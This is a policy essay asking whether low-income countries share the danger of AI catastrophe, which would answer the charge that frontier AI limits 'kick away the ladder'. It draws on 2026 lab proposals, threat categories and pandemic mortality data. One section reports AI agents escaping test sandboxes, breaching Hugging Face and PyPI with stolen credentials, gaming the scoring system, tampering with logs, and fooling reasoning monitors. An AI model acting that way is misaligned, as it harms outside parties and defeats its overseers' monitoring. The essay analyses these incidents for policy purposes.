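# Shared exposure to AI catastrophe as a reply to the ladder-pulling charge against frontier AI limits

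## The ladder-pulling charge and the reply from shared danger

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build it, nearly all of them in the United States and China. During 2026, the heads of several of the American companies began asking for rules that would slow the whole field. Frontier limits are rules that cap, slow or set conditions on the training or release of frontier AI, whoever builds it.

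The ladder-pulling charge is an old objection that those who lead in a technology like to close off the route by which they rose. Critics who apply it to frontier AI say that the countries and companies now building it want limits because limits would deny others the same path.

Defenders of limits can answer that an AI catastrophe might spread beyond the country where it started. People in Malawi might die along with people in California if AI systems began acting against human intentions and people could no longer correct or stop them (loss of control), or if somebody used an AI system to design a biological weapon. Malawi would then have its own reasons to want the limits, regardless of Californians' motives. This shared-danger reply concerns late-developing countries, meaning low- and middle-income countries that do not now build frontier AI. China is a middle-income country, but it counts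 as an incumbent because Chinese companies build frontier AI.

### Where the ladder comes from

The ladder image comes from Friedrich List, a German economist who lived in Pennsylvania in the 1820s and supported protectionism in American tariff debates. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), he described it as a common trick that anyone who reaches the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up", so that nobody can follow. He was referring to Britain, whose manufacturers had grown up behind tariffs and shipping restrictions. Once no foreign rival could match them, British statesmen and economists embraced free trade and recommended it to everyone else. List wanted the German states to trade freely with one another and to tax foreign manufactures until their own young industries could compete.

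The case for sheltering young industries was older than List. The Online Library of Liberty's *Friedrich List and Manufacturing Power* traces it to Adam Smith, who in 1776 allowed such protection as a qualified exception to free trade, and to Alexander Hamilton, who argued for it openly in 1791. List added the accusation that the people preaching against tariffs had used them themselves.

The development economist Ha-Joon Chang revived the accusation in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). By Chang's figures, Britain's average tariff on manufactured goods fell from around 50 percent in 1820 to zero by 1875. The United States, still catching up in 1875, kept its own at 40 to 50 percent. In the late twentieth century, rich governments and the international lenders they dominate advised poor countries to drop tariffs and subsidies. Chang criticized this advice because the rich countries had used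 both at a similar stage of development.

The same charge can be made about AI. The leading companies got ahead by training ever more capable models with hardly any legal restriction on capability, and came to favor restraint once they were in the lead. The analogy is imperfect, though. Britain gave up little when it dropped tariffs that its factories no longer needed, whereas a frontier limit binds the leader first. Most late-developing countries are also far from building models that such a limit would restrict. Still, a cap can lock in the current ranking of countries as well as slow development, which gives those at the bottom a reason to complain.

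### What the laboratories asked for in 2026

In July, before their bosses acted, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI. They reasoned that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

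On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could be catastrophic. He proposed slowing model improvement without stopping it. If developers gained even an extra year or two this way and used it to make models safe, he argued, the risk would fall a great deal.

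The plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The response was quick. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories, which seldom agree, endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span.

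More detail came on November 30, from two companies on the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a US law with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- the embedded evaluators again;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

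OpenAI's proposal is shorter and in one way more radical, since it concerns how capable AI should become at all. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more able, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit is, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the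 future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits.

This vagueness matters for the ladder-pulling charge. Ghana's government cannot yet work out what the country would lose under OpenAI's limits, because nobody has proposed a number. Ghana also has no obvious part in setting them. The parties in Amodei's September plan are frontier companies, democratic governments and authoritarian governments. Ghana is a democracy, but it has no frontier company to slow down.

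### Three complaints in one image

List's sentence combines a claim about what the climber wants with a claim about what happens to everyone below. People who talk of pulling up the ladder may mean either of these, or they may be complaining about unfairness.

Some mean that the incumbents want limits in order to protect their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a domestic version of this complaint. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. This raises the question of whether such a company should help set the pace. Karpf is writing about firms regulating themselves and doesn't discuss poor countries, but people there could have the same suspicion.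 Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is presumably meant to reassure Americans who worry about China, but an official in Jakarta could understandably take it as evidence that the limits are meant to protect that lead.

The complaint about bad effect does not depend on motives. Even if everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI is sincere, frontier limits might keep other countries poor by delaying systems that would have helped their farmers, doctors and schools. The limits might also keep those countries dependent, because a country that is barred from building its own frontier system has to rent one from someone who built one earlier, on the owner's terms.

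Another complaint is that the terms are unfair. The critic may concede that limits would leave every country better off than no limits, but object to how they divide the burden. The incumbents have already gained a lot from unrestricted development and did most to create the danger. A late-developing country has gained little and is now expected to share the restraint, perhaps under rules it had no part in writing. Philosophers who study exploitation have long held that a bargain can benefit both sides and still wrong one of them, so this complaint does not depend on anyone ending up worse off.

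People often switch between the three complaints, but one can easily be true without the others. A company could lobby for limits only to protect its share price, and those limits could still save lives in Lagos. Another company could ask for limits out of real fear, and the limits could keep Lagos poor. Evidence against one complaint is therefore often no evidence against the others. For example, showing that Amodei is sincere wouldn't show that anyone in Nigeria gains.

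### Frontier limits and access controls

Much of the resentment that the ladder image stirs up is better directed at access controls than at frontier limits. Access controls keep chips or models from particular countries or users. The best-known are the US export controls that stop Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips. A leader can impose such controls on others and carry on exactly as before, which makes them much closer to what List was complaining about. A frontier limit bars everyone from building or releasing a certain kind of system until some condition holds, and it affects the leading company first.

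The two are easy to confuse because the same people often ask for both, sometimes in one sentence. The third step of the September plan, as Amodei restates it in November, is for the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, that Amodei supports as an answer to the worry that China would overtake a slower America. That part of the package is meant to preserve a small lead. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, in a passage reposted on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

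A country can consistently want frontier limits and object to access controls, or the reverse. The shared-danger reply supports only frontier limits, so anyone who uses it to justify denying chips to Indonesia needs a further argument.

Some measures are hard to classify as either frontier limits or access controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause counts as a frontier limit because it sets a condition on release and applies to customers everywhere. Yet the company's rule lets it use a new model for capabilities research after 14 days, while outsiders wait for as long as the filters take. To a software firm in Nairobi, that will feel a lot like an access control, although a firm in Ohio is in the same position.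 The distinction could blur further if governments enforced a worldwide limit by controlling who gets large numbers of chips, because the limit would then depend on access controls.

### The reply as an argument

With frontier limits separated from access controls, the shared-danger reply comes to this:

1. Some AI catastrophes would reach countries that built none of the systems involved.
2. Frontier limits would lower the danger of such catastrophes.
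3. For late-developing countries, that reduction in danger is worth more than the limits would cost them.
4. So late-developing countries have their own reasons to want frontier limits.
5. So the ladder-pulling charge fails.

In step 4, a country's "own reason" is one based on its own interests, not the interests of those asking it to agree. If Ghana accepts limits because Washington offers aid in return, or because Californians are frightened, it may have a reason to sign, but not the kind the reply requires.

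The first three steps fit into one inequality. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe without limits, p₁ the chance with them, L what the country would lose if the catastrophe happened, and C what the limits would cost it. Then limits are worth having, on a simple expected-value reckoning, if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Step 1 is that L is greater than zero even for a country with no frontier AI. Step 2 is that p₁ is smaller than p₀. Step 3 is that the product on the left is greater than the cost on the right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose limits cut the chance of catastrophe from 3 percent to 2 percent, and a catastrophe would cost the country the equivalent of ten years' income. The reduction is then worth a tenth of a year's income. Limits that lowered income by half a percent in each of ten years would cost half that much, and the country should want them. If they lowered it by 2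 percent a year, they would cost twice what they were worth. So whether the argument succeeds can depend on a percentage point or two of annual income, even when nobody disputes that the danger is real and shared.

Step 1 would be false if every plausible catastrophe stayed within the countries that build the systems, or did only trivial harm elsewhere. Step 2 would be false if developers evaded the limits, or if careful developers slowed down and reckless ones took the lead. Step 3 would be false for any country that would lose more from delayed growth and medicine than it gained in safety.

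Step 4 would not follow if the country could get the same safety another way with less sacrifice, since limits can be better than nothing and still not be what the country should want. Step 5 would not follow if any version of the charge could be true of a country that has its own reasons to want limits, and the complaint about unfair terms seems to be such a version.

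## Which AI catastrophes would reach countries that build no frontier AI

The shared-danger reply depends on whether a catastrophe that starts in one country would harm people in another. It needs only one AI danger that would spread this way, provided that danger is likely enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. It also matters whether the harm could reach people who don't use AI themselves. If it couldn't, Malawi could perhaps protect itself by avoiding the technology, and would have less reason to care what anyone does in California.

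### A pandemic started with AI help

A pandemic is the clearest example. If someone used an AI system to help make a contagious pathogen and released it, infected travelers would spread it to other countries, whether or not people there used computers. Covid-19 reached every inhabited continent within about two months of the first reports from Wuhan, and Malawi confirmed its first cases about five weeks later.

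A pathogen would have to be contagious to reach distant countries. A chemical weapon or toxin made with AI's help would kill people near the release but not people on other continents. Experts often assess biological and chemical weapons together, but only some biological weapons could spread that far.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public assessment of the danger, and was written with advice from a panel that included nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia. It reports that one OpenAI model beat 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. In one experiment, AI systems without those safeguards helped people substantially more than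 the internet alone did on tasks that stood in for weapons work. Specialized biological design software is also a worry, since only 3 percent of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

Sceptics reply that information is not the main obstacle. An attacker still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures, and most novices would presumably fail. Earlier experiments of the same kind found little or no effect, although they had few participants and tested models that are now old. Part of this disagreement is about who the attacker would be. Practical barriers are a good reason to doubt that a novice with a chatbot could succeed, but they are less reassuring if the attacker is a trained biologist whom AI makes faster. Experts still disagree about whether AI would help novices or trained biologists more.

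Nobody can turn this into a reliable value for p₀, the chance of catastrophe without limits. A realistic experiment might break national security laws or the treaty against biological weapons, so researchers often have to test harmless substitutes. Premise 1 doesn't depend on the value of p₀, because it requires only that such a pandemic would spread if it happened, which is hard to doubt.

### Loss of control

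In the extreme version of this danger, an AI system copies itself onto computers that its developers don't control, gathers money and computing power, and defeats attempts to shut it down. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues imagine such a system altering the Earth's environment to make computing faster, or disempowering people so that they cannot interfere with its goals. Either would affect countries that had never used the system.

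Smaller catastrophes wouldn't spread so far. Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger depends partly on where people deploy a system, including how critical the surrounding machinery is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. If an AI system running a power grid went wrong, the people who depended on that grid would suffer. Ghana could avoid this by keeping AI away from its own grid. People could also hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose the ability to take them back. That would presumably hit heavy users first, and probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

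Experts disagree widely about how likely the extreme version is. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The skeptics can point out that most of the worrying evidence comes from laboratory setups. One model copied what appeared to be its own code to a new server, but only when researchers gave it the opportunity. To escape permanently, a system would have to combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world while people tried to stop it.

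In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems could not do this. Agents lost track of long tasks, and nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack by itself. But their evidence ended in December 2025, and by the end of July 2026 both observations looked out of date.

### The models that left their tests

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face that helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran them as separate agents in sealed environments, without the safeguards of the models it sells. According to OpenAI, the agents got onto the internet through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They then found login credentials exposed online and used them to break into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material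 to help them solve the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company calling this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

The agents had also begun leaving one another notes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, into about 1,200 agents. The agents found a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept such cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

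OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that models had begun swapping notes that spring, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into an account belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

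Anthropic then checked its own records and on July 30 disclosed three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organizations. In August it found a fourth case, from January, among test records that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found nothing else as serious. The company is most worried about a model called Claude Mythos 5. It was told that it had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and it did. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Anthropic later explained that the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The company's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, a long time for agents that are said to lose track of long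 tasks.

The PyPI case is the most relevant to a country that builds no frontier AI. Programmers in Dhaka and Seattle both use PyPI, and either could have installed the wrong package without using AI or having heard of Anthropic. So the incident is direct evidence for premise 1, though on a tiny scale.

These incidents are weaker evidence that a catastrophe is coming. A sceptic can fairly blame them on poor security. The Claude models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). 杨's *AI安全警报！Anthropic、OpenAI接连“越狱”，专家警告国家安全风险* quotes Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, who calls both companies negligent. If Williams is right, better security might be enough, without slowing AI progress. The models were also still working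 on the exercises their developers had set. Claude did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done, and one Claude model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. OpenAI began containing its agents on the day it connected them with the break-in. People could still stop the systems, so none of these incidents was a loss of control.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since backed away from that reading, which was its most charitable one. Its researchers later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In an artificial version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer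 models did so about 30 percent of the time, which is better but still concerning.

Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as fake. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior. The monitoring that sceptics trust can evidently work, but it matters a lot which kind a company uses and whether it is switched on. Gregory Allen, a former US defense official, pointed out in 杨's article that nobody knows how many similar intrusions have gone unnoticed.

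The incidents are some evidence that a capable system will recklessly harm strangers while pursuing a task, but little evidence about whether a system would try to escape human control permanently.

### Attacks on shared digital and financial systems

Computer attacks spread across borders long before frontier AI. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine. It infected the network of the shipping company Maersk and disrupted a terminal at India's largest container port, near Mumbai. India had no part in the conflict, but it used the same shipping company. An AI-assisted attack could spread the same way, through the cloud services, payment networks and software libraries that rich and poor countries share.

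AI systems have become good at the work involved in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which one agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in real software. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion. According to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute found that a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had network access. The institute warned that its practice networks were easier targets than real ones.

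It is much less clear whether any of this adds up to catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mostly made familiar attacks faster or larger, and they could not tell whether it had increased the overall damage. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws before attackers get to them. People also usually recover from computer failures by restoring the data and reopening the port. An attack would probably have to disable many essential services at once and keep them down for weeks to count as a catastrophe.

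A country's exposure would depend on how much it uses connected systems, whether or not it uses AI. Kenya has few frontier AI engineers but runs much of its economy on M-Pesa, a mobile-money service. A long M-Pesa failure would hurt people who have never used a chatbot, though it would do less harm in a village that trades mostly in cash.

### The six dangers in the Global South

Most writing on AI catastrophe comes from rich countries and pays little attention to places like Malawi. Abungu and colleagues, in their paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, look at the matter from the other end. They ask what would happen to Global South countries (they exclude China) if AI systems came to match or exceed people at economically valuable tasks. They describe six dangers:

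- a harsher economy, as companies in rich countries automate work that they used to send abroad;
- more destructive wars, as governments and armed groups acquire autonomous weapons;
- more repressive and longer-lasting authoritarian rule;
- manipulation by AI systems, in countries where surveys find high trust in technology;
- deeper subordination of local cultures to Western ones, because developers train models mostly on Western material;
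- mass death, possibly extending to human extinction, from AI systems whose goals conflict with human well-being.

Only the last of these dangers, as described, is a global catastrophe. The paper mentions biological weapons, which could spread worldwide, but mainly as something warring parties might use. The other dangers would hit Global South countries especially hard because of conditions there, such as weak courts, frequent wars or an economy built on cheap labor.

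This makes the paper less useful to the shared-danger reply than its title suggests. Economic harm, for example, can reach a country without being shared. If American companies replace call centers in Manila with AI, Filipinos lose their jobs whether or not anyone in the Philippines uses AI, while the American companies save money. The Philippines could then have its own reason to want slower AI development, because its interests conflict with those of the incumbents. Someone could accept this argument from unequal danger while thinking that AI catastrophe is science fiction.

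Abungu and colleagues also argue that poorer countries can do little on their own to keep the harm out. People can get around a government's block on an AI service by using a virtual private network, which disguises their location. Even China's elaborate internet controls don't block everything. The computers that run the service may also be in another country, beyond the reach of local law. As of December 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society.

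This argument is convincing about chatbots and manipulation, since anyone with a phone can get round a ban. It is less convincing about AI in ministries and power stations, because a government can decline to install an AI system to run its grid. A pandemic or the extreme form of loss of control poses a worse problem. The harm doesn't arrive through anyone's use of AI in the country, so there may be nothing there to regulate.

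The paper concludes that Global South countries should try to influence how others develop AI, for instance by forming coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments. It doesn't call for a cap on frontier AI.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India and Brazil could help determine whether an AI catastrophe happens. Developers might train dangerous systems in data centers there, or rely on workers there to rate a model's answers during training. Local engineers might also modify powerful models that others have released for download. If so, events in Bangalore could also endanger people in California. The paper takes it as plausible that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, so it provides no further evidence that one is likely.

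### Coups with imported AI

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally, or hold on to it, needs soldiers to occupy the streets, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the ministries running. These people sometimes refuse, and AI systems that could do enough of their work would remove that check. Abungu and colleagues suggest that autocrats may prefer AI to human enforcers because it is less likely to disobey out of conscience or overthrow them.

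A small group might use AI to seize power in a leading country, and foreigners would then have to live with a superpower that nobody at home could restrain. The group might also secretly tamper with a model during development to give it a hidden objective, which would affect every government that used the model. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, according to Bengio and colleagues, but nobody has established that such tampering would work in practice, and some experts expect ordinary security to prevent it.

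Poorer countries would arguably be hit first. An American company can, without breaking American law, sell a system that helps a general seize power in another country. Courts and journalists there may be too weak to stop him, and a foreign power may welcome the result if the new ruler offers minerals or a military base. Something similar has happened with older tools. The United Fruit Company, an American business that owned vast amounts of land in Guatemala, lobbied for the US-backed overthrow of the country's elected government in 1954. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

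These cases show that outsiders sometimes help people seize or keep power in poorer countries, but not that AI would make much difference. Soldiers overthrew governments in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023 without needing frontier AI. AI would probably do more to keep a ruler in power, through cheap and constant surveillance, than to put one there. That surveillance might run well on older models that frontier limits wouldn't cover.

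If the danger is real anyway, Zambians would have a strong reason to want conditions on the sale of such systems, perhaps stronger than any American has. But a coup in Lusaka might do no harm in Washington, and some people in Washington might even welcome it. The danger would affect many countries separately, without spreading from one to the next, so it fits badly with the claim that everyone faces the same catastrophe.

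A country's "own reasons" for limiting AI could mean its citizens' reasons or its rulers'. Citizens may want to limit AI that could entrench their rulers, while the rulers want to buy it. The citizens can't protect themselves by staying away from AI, because the rulers decide whether to use it. The rulers would also negotiate any treaty on frontier limits.

The table below sorts the dangers by how far they would reach and by whether they depend on AI use in the country harmed.

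| Danger | Reach | Does it depend on local AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Worldwide, if the pathogen is contagious enough | No |
| Loss of control, extreme form | Worldwide | No |
| Loss of control over AI in local infrastructure | Mostly the people who rely on that infrastructure | Yes |
| Attack on shared digital or financial systems | Wide, wherever people use those systems | No, but it depends on connected technology |
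| Seizure of power in a leading country | Possibly worldwide, through that country's power abroad | No, except where it works through tampered models |
| Coup or entrenched rule with imported AI | One country at a time | Yes, by the rulers or plotters |
| More destructive wars | The countries at war and perhaps their neighbors | Yes, by at least one side |
| Loss of export work to automation | Countries that sell cheap labor | No |
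| Manipulation and cultural subordination | Wherever people use the systems | Mostly yes |

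## Whether poorer countries would suffer more or less than rich ones

A catastrophe that reaches every country could still kill far more people in some than in others. The inequality behind the shared-danger reply has a single term, L, for a country's loss, and it helps to split L in two. Reach is the chance that a catastrophe beginning elsewhere harms the country at all. Severity is how much the country loses if it does, counted here as the share of its people who die, since deaths are the easiest loss to compare. Then

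expected loss = probability × reach × severity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country of 20 million people faces a 1 percent chance of an AI-assisted pandemic starting somewhere in the world. If one started, it would have a 90 percent chance of reaching the country, where it would kill 2 percent of the population. The expected loss is 3,600 lives. If better nutrition and nursing cut the death rate to 0.5 percent, the expected loss would fall to 900.

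Resilience, a country's capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it, lowers severity in the formula. DNA companies lower the probability when they screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a closed border lowers reach. Bengio and colleagues define resilience more broadly, to include resisting harms as well as absorbing them, and judge that efforts to build it against AI are uneven and largely untested.

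### How much resilience can matter

Resilience makes less difference in the most severe catastrophes, because no country can lose more than its whole population. If a resilient country loses half its people, a fragile one can lose at most twice that share. In the table, people in the fragile country are assumed to have four times the odds of dying (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving).

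| Deaths in the resilient country | Deaths in the fragile country | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 31% | 3.1 | 21 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 30 |
| 90% | 97% | 1.1 | 7 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The top row shows a catastrophe that kills 1 percent of people overall, assuming the two countries are the same size. The death rate in the fragile country is four times that in the resilient one in this row, but almost the same in the bottom row. The gap in percentage points is widest in the middle of the table, so resilience would save the most lives in a catastrophe far worse than Covid-19 but well short of extinction.

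In the bottom row, the resilient country has about four times as many survivors. This hardly changes the expected loss, but it might determine whether anyone rebuilds.

In the extreme form of loss of control, Malawi would lose about the same share of its people as California, and better hospitals wouldn't help either place. Such a catastrophe can also account for most of the expected deaths even if it is much less likely than a pandemic. For the country of 20 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance that everybody dies is an expected loss of 20,000 lives, more than five times the loss from the pandemic above. Anyone who takes extinction from AI even slightly seriously can therefore treat the difference between rich and poor countries as minor. But those who dismiss it as science fiction have to base the shared-danger reply on smaller catastrophes, where that difference matters a lot.

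### The influenza of 1918

The best evidence on income and death in a very bad pandemic comes from the influenza of 1918 to 1920. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) calculated how many more people than usual died in places that kept good death records at the time. The sample covered 27 countries, 24 US states and 9 Indian provinces, according to CIDRAP News' *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (2006). Wisconsin lost 0.25 percent of its people, while the Central Provinces and Berar, in British India, lost 7.8 percent, or 31 times as much.

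Income per person explained about half of the variation in death rates in the 1918 flu pandemic. A 10 percent higher income was associated with 9 to 10 percent fewer deaths, so on this pattern a place with a tenth of the income would lose roughly ten times the share of its people. Doctors had no antibiotics or ventilators in 1918, and Murray and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to nutrition, other illnesses, conditions in poor communities and basic supportive care.

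They then estimated that a similar virus would have killed 62 million people in 2004, with a range of 51 to 81 million, and that 96 percent of the deaths would have been in the developing world. Much of that share reflects population, since about 85 percent of people lived there, but it still implies a death rate roughly four times the rich world's, as shown in the top row of the table.

Other experts doubted that rich countries would suffer so little. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, pointed out that the projection has them losing only a third of the share of their population they lost in 1918, which seemed optimistic. Michael Osterholm, who directs the infectious disease center that publishes CIDRAP News, argued that rich countries depend on just-in-time deliveries, that their hospitals have almost no spare capacity, and that about 80 percent of their medicines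 come from offshore factories. People in poorer countries might cope better with food shortages because more of them know how to grow their own.

Covid-19 was a partial test of Osterholm's argument. Rich countries ran short of masks, ventilators and computer chips, but their supermarkets mostly stayed stocked. A much deadlier disease might keep truck drivers and power-station workers at home, so the argument may still be right about the sort of pandemic people fear from AI.

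### Covid-19 and the advantage of youth

Covid-19 killed mainly old people, and poorer countries have proportionally fewer of them. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) took death rates from rich countries and adjusted them for the age, sex and existing illnesses of other populations. They predicted that 0.11 percent of infected people would die in western sub-Saharan Africa, against 1.07 percent in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. They warned that the figures for poorer regions were lower bounds, because the underlying rates came from countries with advanced hospitals.

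The warning seems to have been justified. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, 2022) compared infections with deaths, using the antibody surveys of representative samples carried out in developing countries by February 2021. At any given age, an infected person was about twice as likely to die as in a rich country. Older people also caught the virus about as often as younger ones, which suggests that these countries could do little to shield them. Their younger populations roughly offset their weaker health care, so the typical fatality rate across all ages was about 0.5 percent, similar to that of rich countries.

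*Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), a larger study based on 2,073 surveys, instead finds that sub-Saharan African and Asian countries generally had the lowest fatality rates, even after adjusting for age. The highest adjusted rates were in Peru, Portugal, Oman, Spain and Mexico, which have little in common economically. But the surveys came from only 53 countries and the estimates cover 190, which means many of the African figures are predictions from a statistical model.

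This dispute is hard to settle because many African countries don't count their dead. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) had monthly death totals for the pandemic from just 6 of the 47 countries in the World Health Organization's Africa region. It estimated 14.83 million more deaths than normal worldwide in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the number that governments had reported as Covid-19 deaths. More than half were in lower-middle-income countries. India alone had about 4.74 million, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 6.5 million. In Peru, deaths nearly doubled. Africa's deaths rose by an estimated 8 percent, less than Europe's 17 percent, but the African estimate is the least certain.

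Deaths per person also don't closely track income. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools results for 79 countries, puts the excess at 136 deaths per 100,000 people in developing countries and 68 in developed ones. The two worst-hit countries in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* are Bulgaria, a member of the European Union, and Lesotho, in southern Africa. Middle-income countries may have been especially vulnerable because they had many old people at risk from the virus and hospitals too weak to save them.

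Covid-19 is decent evidence that poorer countries suffered more than rich ones on average, but it is weak evidence about the very poorest. It was also easier on countries with young populations than another pandemic might be. The 1918 influenza killed mostly young adults, and half of Malawi's people are younger than about 18. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen would have no reason to spare them. Malawi would then lose the advantage of youth and still have weak health care, which roughly doubled the risk at every age in Levin's results.

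### The wait for vaccines

How badly a country suffers also depends on when it gets the medicines, and most poorer countries depend on foreigners for that. One year after the first Covid-19 vaccination outside a trial, 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, and under 4 percent in low-income ones. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), which reports these figures, uses a model of the epidemic in 185 countries and territories to estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths that year. The estimate was 66 deaths prevented per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than 3 in low-income ones. Part of the gap is because rich countries had more old people to save, but much of it is due to supply. If every low-income country had reached the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its people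 by the end of 2021, vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths there.

The timing of vaccination mattered as well as the number of doses. Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues (2023) modeled 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries from October 2020 to October 2021 in *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*. These countries began vaccinating one to four months after the United States. They estimated that if the countries had vaccinated at the American daily rate per person, they would have avoided between 54 and 94 percent of their COVID-19 deaths, depending on the country. If the countries had started on the American date with only the doses they actually received, they would have avoided between 6 and 50 percent.

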